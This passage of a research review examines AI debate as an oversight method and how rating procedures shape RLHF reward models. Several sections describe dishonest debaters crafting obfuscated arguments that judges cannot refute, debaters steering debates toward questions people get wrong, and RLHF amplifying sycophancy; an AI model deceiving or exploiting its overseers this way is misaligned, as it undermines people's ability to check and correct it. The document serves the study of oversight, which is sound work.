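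Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, or giving judges more reason to be accurate. But they classified only the wrong verdicts. If judges who were right also stopped after one round a quarter of the time, stopping early would not explain the mistakes. Randomly assigning judges to a minimum of one or two rounds would show whether stopping early causes mistakes and whether the 0.05-point penalty makes judges hurry.

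Longer debates haven't clearly helped AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. Recchia and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the strongest comparison protocol used two consultants, one for each answer, with no exchange between them.

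Rebuttals could still matter for training even if they don't change the verdict in a single debate. A debater who knows that the opponent may reply has a reason not to lie, which is why Michael and colleagues want debaters to argue as if another round could always follow. Elasky and colleagues didn't study that effect.

### How the judge reports a verdict

Judges who give only a winner can't show that a debate left them confused. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make an "obfuscated argument", which has so many steps that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can say where. A judge may be unable to tell it from a long, sound argument. Michael and colleagues did not see this often in the story debates, but they suggest recording probabilities so that a confused judge can stay near 50 per cent.

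This works only if judges know when they are confused. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges were right 88 per cent of the time when they claimed at least 95 per cent confidence. In the other three set-ups, judges were right 74 to 80 per cent of the time, but the average judge scored below the −1 that someone would get by saying 50 per cent without reading anything. Most of this shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds. Without that penalty, these judges would have scored close to −1, so their stated probabilities were still little better than always saying 50 per cent.

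Khan and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident in debates. In debates without questions, 65 per cent of verdicts had at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those were right. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the judges' probabilities after debate were only slightly more useful than no information. Judges may become overconfident when they care about the subject, although the experiments also differed in their judges and debaters. A confidence threshold that works for stories may therefore not work for medical claims.

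The question put to the judge matters too. The original proposal for debate had the judge vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They instead asked judges for the probability that the question's author had marked each answer as correct. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. In about two of the 24 wrong verdicts, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater. A strict rule would have guaranteed those losses. However, a real user's question has no marked answer, and the right reading of it depends on why the user asked, which the debaters may not know.

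### Mistakes that debaters can look for

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving considers what debate could achieve if judges are consistently wrong about some questions and nobody knows which ones. He assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some collection. In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob can overrule the judge's answers by choosing a rule for which answers to replace, but the rule may apply to at most a fraction ε of the collection.

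Bob can replace the judge's mistaken answers, but he can also replace correct ones, so Alice needs an argument that survives the loss of any small set of answers. This rules out an argument that depends on one judgement. An argument with several separate lines of support might succeed. Irving shows that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists. He is less sure what would happen with realistic limits on computing power.

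The result also depends on the collection of questions, because trained debaters may steer debates towards the few that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get those wrong.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare with people's answers. Dai also suspected that few arguments would survive Bob's interference, because the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny share of the whole collection, and Bob might be able to replace all of them.

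Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and use these answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε is about the largest at which debate still makes useful progress, and the judges' real error rate may be higher. Using expert teams is better, but it can't reveal mistakes that experts and ordinary judges share. Dai's objection therefore still holds for the questions where debate would be most useful.

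Buhl and colleagues need a similar assumption. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe for a particular use. The system in their sketch does AI research inside a company. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so an AI model would imitate their verdicts. The argument works only if people's systematic error is below some limit and the imitation adds little further error.

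Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring people's errors in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but the error rate may differ in other subjects. On questions without known answers, they can look for known biases but may miss others. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, where Buhl and colleagues expect more bias. Even without those questions, they think getting good human verdicts will be among the hardest parts. They hope to improve the verdicts with better tools and by choosing the right number and type of judges, which is also the aim of Voudouris's juries.

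Trial debates are harder to interpret because the judging procedure affects the judgements. A low error rate among judges who can ask questions and take their time is weak evidence of how accurate judges will be when they read a finished transcript in a hurry. Trial debates should therefore use the same procedure as the debates that produce training labels.

### Judges who write their own counterarguments

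The opponent in a debate already supplies counterarguments, and a judge who can't see the story is unlikely to think of a better one than a debater who has read it. The judge might also struggle to think of any and wrongly conclude that none exist, as people did in the hindsight experiments. There is therefore a stronger case for asking the judge to write counterarguments in consultancy, where nobody else provides them.

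Even so, a judge who is given an objection may not use it. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of wrong verdicts in debates between people, and some verdicts had more than one cause. In 38 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29 per cent the dishonest debater had exploited a mistaken intuition. Writing down the best case against the favoured answer might have helped in both cases. In 46 per cent, the honest debater had left out important evidence from the story, which the judge could not have supplied without access to the story.

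Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest that checking an objection is more useful than repeating it. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer much less often after the critic had responded. The experiments covered only five pairings, all of AI models, so this is only a hypothesis about people.

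Liu and colleagues propose that judges assess the evidence, the logic and each side's responses to counterarguments before deciding, but they did not test this. None of the human debate experiments described here randomly assigned judges to write counterarguments. Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues wrote reasons only with their final verdicts, while those in the study by Michael and colleagues wrote comments to the debaters as part of the normal procedure.

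A direct test would randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy, and randomly assign some judges within each protocol to write a counterargument. If writing improved accuracy only in consultancy, the opponent in a debate would already be providing the same benefit. If it also helped in debate, researchers could add a group of judges who write down the opponent's strongest objection instead of inventing a new one. Comparing the groups would test whether judges need more counterarguments or just need to focus on the ones they have.

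## How changed labels change a reward model

When a developer adds a step before the rater's verdict, the labels change, but the developer usually trains the reward model as if they depended only on the answers. Adding a term for the procedure to the Bradley–Terry formula makes it easier to see which procedure effects the reward model learns and which cancel out.

### A term for the elicitation step

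Suppose that writing a counterargument makes raters favour answers that hedge, perhaps because a hedged answer is harder to object to. The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + d(x_A − x_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that fit the choices of raters who skip the step. The variable x measures a feature of an answer, for example 1 if the answer hedges and 0 if it doesn't, and d is how far the step moves raters towards answers with that feature, in log-odds. If both answers hedge, x_A − x_B is zero and the step makes no difference.

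Training fits one score per answer to the verdicts, and the score r + dx fits them perfectly. The reward model therefore learns to give hedged answers d extra points. The developer can't identify the cause from the labels alone, because raters who liked hedging that much would produce the same data without the extra step. To find d, the developer has to compare raters who took the step with raters who didn't. In the earlier counterargument example, support for A fell from 70 to 55 per cent, a shift of −0.65 in log-odds.

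A step's effect may instead depend only on screen position. If the step favours the answer on the left by an amount b, the extra term is +b when A is on the left and −b when A is on the right. If the developer randomizes positions, two equally good answers each win half the time, so the learned gap is zero. If A is better, the position effect makes the gap slightly smaller but can't reverse it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took a stricter precaution when they had GPT-3.5 compare answers. They asked about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if GPT-3.5's preference changed.

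Randomizing position works because an answer's position then no longer depends on the answer. A developer can't randomize hedging this way because it is part of the answer.

### How training enlarges a small gap

Suppose A and B are equally good, but A hedges and B doesn't, and d is 0.4. Since sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, about 60 per cent of raters prefer A, and the reward model learns to score A 0.4 higher than B.

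RLHF usually rewards the language model for high scores and penalizes it, with strength β, for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds on A by exp(4), or about 55. A model that originally wrote the two answers equally often would now write A about 98 per cent of the time.

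Mixing in labels from raters who skipped the step reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If half the labels come from such raters, who split evenly, about 55 per cent of all labels favour A and the learned gap is about 0.20.

| Labels from raters who took the step | Labels that favour A | Learned gap | A's share after training, β = 1 | A's share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 0.40 | 60% | 98% |
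| Half | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| A tenth | 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| None | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, since the value of d is invented and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution. In the table, the trained model hedges about as often as raters prefer hedging when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, even a mild preference makes it hedge almost always.

Real answers also differ in more than one way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias towards answers that agree with the user, which other researchers have found in existing human labels. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, training increases agreement, to a first approximation, if the agreeing answers that the original model would write have a higher average reward than its other answers.

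The same reasoning applies to hedging. Suppose a model mostly hedges when it doesn't know the answer, and its hedged answers would score 0.5 points lower than its plain ones without a bonus for hedging. A bonus of 0.4 would leave hedged answers 0.1 points behind on average, so training would still reduce hedging, though by less than it should. A developer therefore can't predict from d alone how much a model will hedge.

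### Random mistakes and one-sided ones

Raters also make random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. If each label flips with probability ε, the share of labels for A changes from P to

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(P − 0.5)

If ε is below one half, random flips don't move this share across 50 per cent. They therefore shrink the reward gap between two answers but don't reverse it, and equally good answers still get equal rewards.

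The next table compares random flips with the other effects. Positive numbers mean the hedged answer has the higher reward. In the last two columns, the plain answer is really better by 0.3 points, and β is 0.1.

| What affects the labels | Hedged answer's lead, equally good answers | Hedged answer's lead, plain answer better | Hedged share after training, plain answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
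| 20 per cent of labels flip at random | 0 | −0.18 | 14% |
| A shift of 0.4 towards the left, positions randomized | 0 | −0.29 | 5% |
| A shift of 0.4 towards hedging | +0.40 | +0.10 | 73% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels does less damage here than a shift towards hedging that changes the verdicts of only about a tenth of raters. The shift outweighs the plain answer's real advantage, so training makes the worse, hedged answer more common.

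### What inconsistent ratings contain

Developers often treat inconsistent ratings as random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues, who question whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, think this mixes up four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no view, as when one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A constructed preference varies with what seems important at the time. A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 91 points to a reply that only repeated the user's words. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if it isn't fully settled.

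To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters answer consistently when they see the same item again, when its wording changes, when the options appear in another order, and when different items involve the same value. Raters can pass all these checks and still be answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

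The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, in which someone scored the same reply at least 15 points differently on two occasions. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The exact split is open to argument because it depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

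Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to an AI system are, rather than how harmful its answers are. Two pairs of reworded requests show how noise differs from a systematic shift. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22 per cent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24 per cent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Individual ratings were about equally unstable in both pairs, but averaging over raters removed the effect of wording only in the first pair.

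Ghafouri and colleagues also measured raters' consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a topic with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The 13.2-point difference in the detailed analysis is between the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Dropping half the raters at random would be a useful comparison, because it would probably also change some labels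 close to the threshold.

The measure of inconsistency may also pick up real differences in how harmful requests on the same topic are. A rater who gives a mild request 40 and a severe one 90 varies more within the topic than a rater who gives both 100, but may be judging more carefully. This could explain part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings.

The results suggest that a quality filter can shift labels in one direction as well as change their reliability, so a developer should check which way the average moves after applying one. They don't establish that the harsher ratings are more accurate. They also can't show that an elicitation step, such as writing a counterargument, would make raters more consistent or more severe, because these raters weren't randomly assigned to one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would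 improve a reward model.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied how changing the question put to raters affected the labels and the models trained on them. Their raters were online workers who judged photographs and forum comments, not AI outputs. The researchers invented four sets of rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each set had 2,000 items, and 20 workers judged each item under each version of the question.

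In one version, workers didn't see the rule. They marked which of three features the item had, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any of them. In the other version, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected their reasons. The two versions should logically give the same result, because the rule depended only on the three features.

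Asking workers about features produced more violation labels in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly for 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. In most settings, differences were more common on items where workers disagreed about the features. Telling workers what the features were for didn't eliminate the difference.

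Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, because a false accusation could do harm. The order of the task doesn't seem to explain the result. In a separate check, it made no significant difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the workers' direct verdicts as the correct answers. The models trained on labels about features were less accurate and more often predicted violations that people hadn't seen. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding random errors to 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from removing 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. Unlike random errors, the changed question also pushed the models towards predicting violations.

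Using direct verdicts as the standard gave an advantage to models trained on direct verdicts. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce how people apply a rule, but the other standard is also reasonable if the aim is to record the features.

The models also classified one item at a time, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. If a question made raters equally stricter about A and B, the two shifts would cancel, as they do when both answers hedge. In this experiment, though, labels for contested items tended to change more than labels for clear ones, so a comparison between a borderline answer and a plainly acceptable one could still have a different result.

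### Ratings and rankings

Developers of reward models must choose whether raters score each answer separately or compare two answers directly. To study this choice, Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement from people on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Scores ran from 1 to 7, and raters who compared answers could call them equal.

For 500 pairs of answers, the researchers checked whether the ratings and the direct comparison favoured the same answer. The two methods disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, which is unsurprising on a seven-point scale. The methods favoured opposite answers in about 14 per cent of all pairs.

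Some of this disagreement would probably have occurred without any change of method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, counting half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives about 63 per cent. The sets of labels may not be exactly comparable, but the figures suggest that switching from comparisons to ratings caused little more disagreement than switching raters.

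The researchers then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. For each new instruction, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much the answers chosen by each reward model improved on a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

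| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate when people compared answers | Gain in win rate when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons had a clear lead when people compared answers directly, but not when they rated answers separately. Bansal and colleagues emphasize that each method favoured the model trained on the same kind of label, but the 0.7-point advantage in the last column is too small to be strong evidence of this. It is safer to conclude that a developer would see a large difference between the reward models when testing with comparisons and almost none when testing with ratings.

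The training sets also differed in size (about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons), and the two models used different training formulas. The mismatch between evaluation methods remained after the ratings were converted into comparisons, so the difference in formulas probably doesn't fully explain it. However, GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels, so the experiment can't show how a procedure's effect on people's labels would change a reward model.

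### Reward models trained on people's labels from different procedures

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models from the company Skywork AI, comes closer to such a test. The same people labelled three groups of answer pairs under different conditions. For the first group, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw notes written by a language model, which described the task, how subjective or controversial it was, what a good answer should contain and how to judge that pair. For the third, they followed a full checking procedure. They had to use a search engine when checking facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves.

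The researchers started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better answer. Adding the labels from each condition changed that average as follows.

| What labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes from a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

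The three groups contained different pairs, although the researchers matched them by type of task, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three groups had scores within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.7-point difference between having the notes and having only the answers is therefore hard to distinguish from a difference between the pairs. The full procedure produced a larger gain, which fits the earlier finding that web-page judgements improved when workers had to find evidence. That gain could have come from searching, running code, stricter instructions or extra time.

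An average benchmark score is also a poor guide to which features the reward model learned to favour. For example, labellers who had read that a good answer should contain a warning might have come to favour warnings in general. A reward model could learn this preference and still score higher overall by getting more facts right. To detect the preference, the developer would need to compare how reward models trained on labels made with and without the notes score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include a warning.

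In Skywork's full system, people's labels also serve as examples for language models that label further pairs. The training set contains 26 million selected pairs, far more than people could have checked, so a change in how people label pairs could affect many labels that no person gave.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment outside language models that trained people to judge short segments of behaviour in a particular way, then had them compare segments. When the learning formula matched the training, rewards learned from one trained group's choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from an untrained group's choices. The training aimed to make people's judgements fit the formula, and the experiment did not test a step such as writing a counterargument.

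Smaller features of the labelling screen have received even less attention. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the design of these screens more of an art than a science. For example, it says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. If two answers appear on the screen as the models write them, a quick answer could lose votes for this reason. Showing both finished answers at the same moment would hide the difference in speed, but randomizing which answer appears on the left would not, because raters would still see which one was written faster.

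## Whether to use, fix or remove these effects

A developer who finds that writing a counterargument changes raters' verdicts can adopt the step if they think it improves the verdicts. They can also use the same procedure for every rater and publish the details, or randomly assign raters to different procedures and estimate how much each one changes the labels.

### Adopting a step to get better verdicts

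The best argument for adopting a step is that developers already choose the rest of the rating process. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats that process as mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that people's behaviour leads to a good result. AISI assumes that raters know less than the model they judge and have biases and limited attention. The developer decides whether raters talk to each other, how long they take, what help they get and how much each verdict counts. On this view, a step belongs in the process if it improves the trained model's answers.

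Nobody yet knows which steps pass that test. AISI asks whether discussion before a rating improves alignment, and whether extra time for reflection is worth collecting fewer labels. It says the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, presumably because more thought changes little in either case. It is an open question whether people do this when they judge AI outputs. AISI also asks whether developers should give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

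For debate and similar protocols, AISI wants small trials with people before larger ones, partly to find out whether slight changes to the input produce very different outcomes. A debate protocol might be accurate on average and still be fragile if rewording the question often reverses the verdict.

AISI assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know. Where there is no such ground truth, a developer who adopts a step in the rating procedure may just be steering raters towards the answers the developer likes.

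### Teaching people a rule for choosing

The most direct test of influencing raters on purpose used a simple computer game instead of AI-written text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare pairs of short routes that a delivery van took across a grid. The van lost one point for each move on an ordinary road and two on brick. It gained one point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Everyone learned these values before comparing routes.

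An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume how people make them. It can assume that people prefer the route with the higher score so far, which researchers call partial return. Or it can assume that people prefer the route with less regret, where

regret = best possible score from the start − (score so far + best possible score from the route's end)

Suppose route A collects two coins and scores −1, but ends where the van can gain at most 42 more points. Route B collects no coins and scores −3, but ends where the van can gain up to 47 more. A has the higher score so far, but B has less regret because the van can finish with 44 points instead of 41.

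The researchers tried three ways of making people follow one of these rules. They displayed the relevant numbers beside each route, trained people to calculate them, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, compared with a control group.

| What the researchers did | Rule | People (changed / control) | Choices matching the rule, control → changed | Better rewards learned? |
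|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Trained people | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | No |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
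| Reworded the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told people to use them. But developers could rarely do this, because they would need to know the rewards the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training included a worked example, practice with feedback and warnings about how not to choose. The trained groups also got a question that named their rule, asking, for example, which path had the highest score so far, so the results combine the effects of training and wording.

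People in the rewording experiment had no such training. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect.

For the last column, the researchers used the matching rule to infer point values from each group's choices, then simulated a van that tried to maximize them. "Yes" means the van drove nearly optimally more often than with values from the control group's choices. Training people to use the score so far made their choices fit the rule much better, but the inferred values were worse. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the rule. Adding a point to every move doesn't change which of two three-move routes scores higher, but it can change whether the van should reach its destination quickly.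 Labels can therefore fit an algorithm's assumptions better without leading it to infer better rewards.

Another experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would give weight to where the van ended up. The wording significantly moved choices towards the regret rule instead of the intended one. A developer who picks a question because it sounds right may also get an unintended effect.

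The results also apply only to people who understood the game. The researchers replaced 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first rewording experiment, because those people did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a route that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, the researchers removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group that learned the regret rule. People took the test after making their choices, so the training may have affected who passed, and the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than their training.

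### Did people change their minds or only their answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences, not what people want. They considered whether the groups had simply learned more about the point values. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both rules best. But in the three main experiments, the choices that best fitted each rule came from the group the researchers had steered towards it.

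This is good evidence that people learned a rule, but weaker evidence about what they wanted. The researchers set the goal by telling people what each event was worth. They didn't measure people's own wishes before and after, so they could hardly have detected a change in those wishes.

After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the score-so-far rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. In the experiment that switched to a new game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, yet people followed the score-so-far rule more closely and found it easier to calculate.

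People can therefore apply a rule without adopting it, as the researchers claim. This should also worry developers, because the labels reflected a rule that raters only partly accepted, and training a reward model on those labels would treat them as the raters' preferences.

With AI answers, it is harder to separate what raters want from how they express it. A rater comparing two condolence letters has no list of point values. If the developer asks which letter shows more understanding of grief, the rater may express an existing preference more clearly or form a new one. The game's two rules also make little difference to most current training of language models, which rewards single replies rather than long sequences of decisions.

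Changing what raters believe is easier to defend than teaching them a rule, provided the new belief is true. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that influencing people's beliefs about what a self-driving car could do significantly affected their preferences when they compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. A rater who overestimates the car might favour a manoeuvre it can't perform safely. Correcting that mistake would make the label more useful, but giving raters a false belief could shift the labels just as easily.

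### Keeping one procedure and documenting it

A developer who doesn't trust any of these steps enough to adopt it can still keep the procedure the same. If a polling company rewords a question halfway through a survey, it can't tell a change in opinion from the effect of the new wording. A developer who changes the rating procedure has the same problem when comparing this year's model with last year's. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because raters' answers determine what a model may say. They find that RLHF falls short of survey standards, including those on whether the questions measure what developers intend and which population the raters represent. From OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they also conclude that developers disclose too little about their raters and instructions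 for outsiders to assess the results.

Even the layout of a form can affect the labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 online workers to five versions of a task. The workers labelled 3,000 tweets, not AI outputs, for hate speech and offensive language. All of them used the same definitions, and each tweet got three labels per version.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
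|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. They trained a language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate, whichever layout's labels the researchers used to test them.

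Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations. If each tweet has a correct label, the layout adds error. If labels from different layouts are equally valid, a researcher who changes the layout changes what the model learns. They think documentation matters most where nobody can establish a correct label. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related argument that developers should check whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

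The difficulty with this policy is that no procedure is neutral. Using a single screen is a choice of procedure, and so is asking for a quick verdict without reasons, which favours whatever a rater notices first. Telling raters what their answers are for can also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew an AI system would learn from it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that if preferences form through interaction, an AI system helps to create the signals that developers train it on.

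Keeping a procedure constant also keeps its systematic error, which doesn't always cancel when a developer compares two models. Suppose a step in the procedure gives hedged answers an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds. The old model hedges in 20 per cent of its answers and the new one in 60 per cent, independently of each other. If raters would like both models equally without the step, the new model wins about 54 per cent of comparisons with it, and the developer measures an improvement that comes from the procedure.

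### Varying the procedure at random

Varying the procedure at random prevents one procedure from influencing every label and lets the developer measure its effect. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) argues for varying the procedure, based on experiments with AI models that label data. A model may give the same labels when the task is repeated but different labels under another reasonable task design. The paper calls this instrument uncertainty and recommends changing the design while keeping the items and the model the same. Asking for confidence can also affect the labels, so discarding low-confidence labels doesn't replace comparing designs. The experiments didn't involve human raters, but the reasoning applies to them too, since they can also give consistent answers when a biased question is repeated.

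If the developer records which raters took a step, the reward model can include it:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + z × d(x_A − x_B))

Here z is 1 for raters who took the step and 0 for those who didn't. As before, x measures a feature such as hedging, and d is the step's effect on how much raters favour it. Because raters are randomly assigned to take the step, the developer can estimate d separately from the scores r. They can then score new answers with r alone, as if no rater had taken the step, or with r + dx, as if every rater had.

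But the formula doesn't determine which score the developer should use. A developer who uses r alone assumes the verdict without the step is right. Halving d produces a compromise that may not match anyone's view.

The developer must also guess which features the step affects. Training a separate reward model on each procedure's labels would avoid this guess, but each model would have fewer labels to learn from. A developer with a limited budget could vary the procedure for only a small share of items, much as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few items as an inexpensive check on consistency. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* warns that comparing two designs can reveal a problem but can't show how much labels would vary across all reasonable designs.

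Differences between procedures may also be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels that follow different rules. For example, people who judge outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge decisions would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both sets if it takes into account which question each group answered.

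### The considered verdict or the immediate one

For items without a ground truth, such as a joke or advice about a family quarrel, the developer has to decide which preference the model should satisfy.

One view is that people's considered preferences should count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions why the preferences people reveal through their behaviour should govern what AI systems do. People sometimes want things that harm them, or adapt their wants to unfair circumstances. The paper considers informed preferences as an alternative. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable, and proposes that a language model guide users through such reflection.

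Raters' immediate reactions may also be useful. Someone who receives a condolence letter will probably respond to its warmth without listing its merits, so a rater who does the same may predict that response better. In the poster experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, people who had listed reasons were less happy with their choice weeks later. Stability alone doesn't show whether immediate or reasoned judgements are better, because a stable preference can rest on a mistake. The students who explained why risk-takers make good firefighters still believed it after learning that the evidence was fictitious.

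"Considered" is not a neutral standard either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that theorists usually define an ideal preference as the one a person would have with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. Wanting to decide under those conditions is itself a preference. A person might want to choose a pension that way but trust their first reaction to a song. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that informed preferences work better as a standard when beliefs are mistaken than when values really change. If someone cares about different things after months of reflection, more information can't determine whether the earlier or the later self should decide.

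The choice is easier once the developer decides what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

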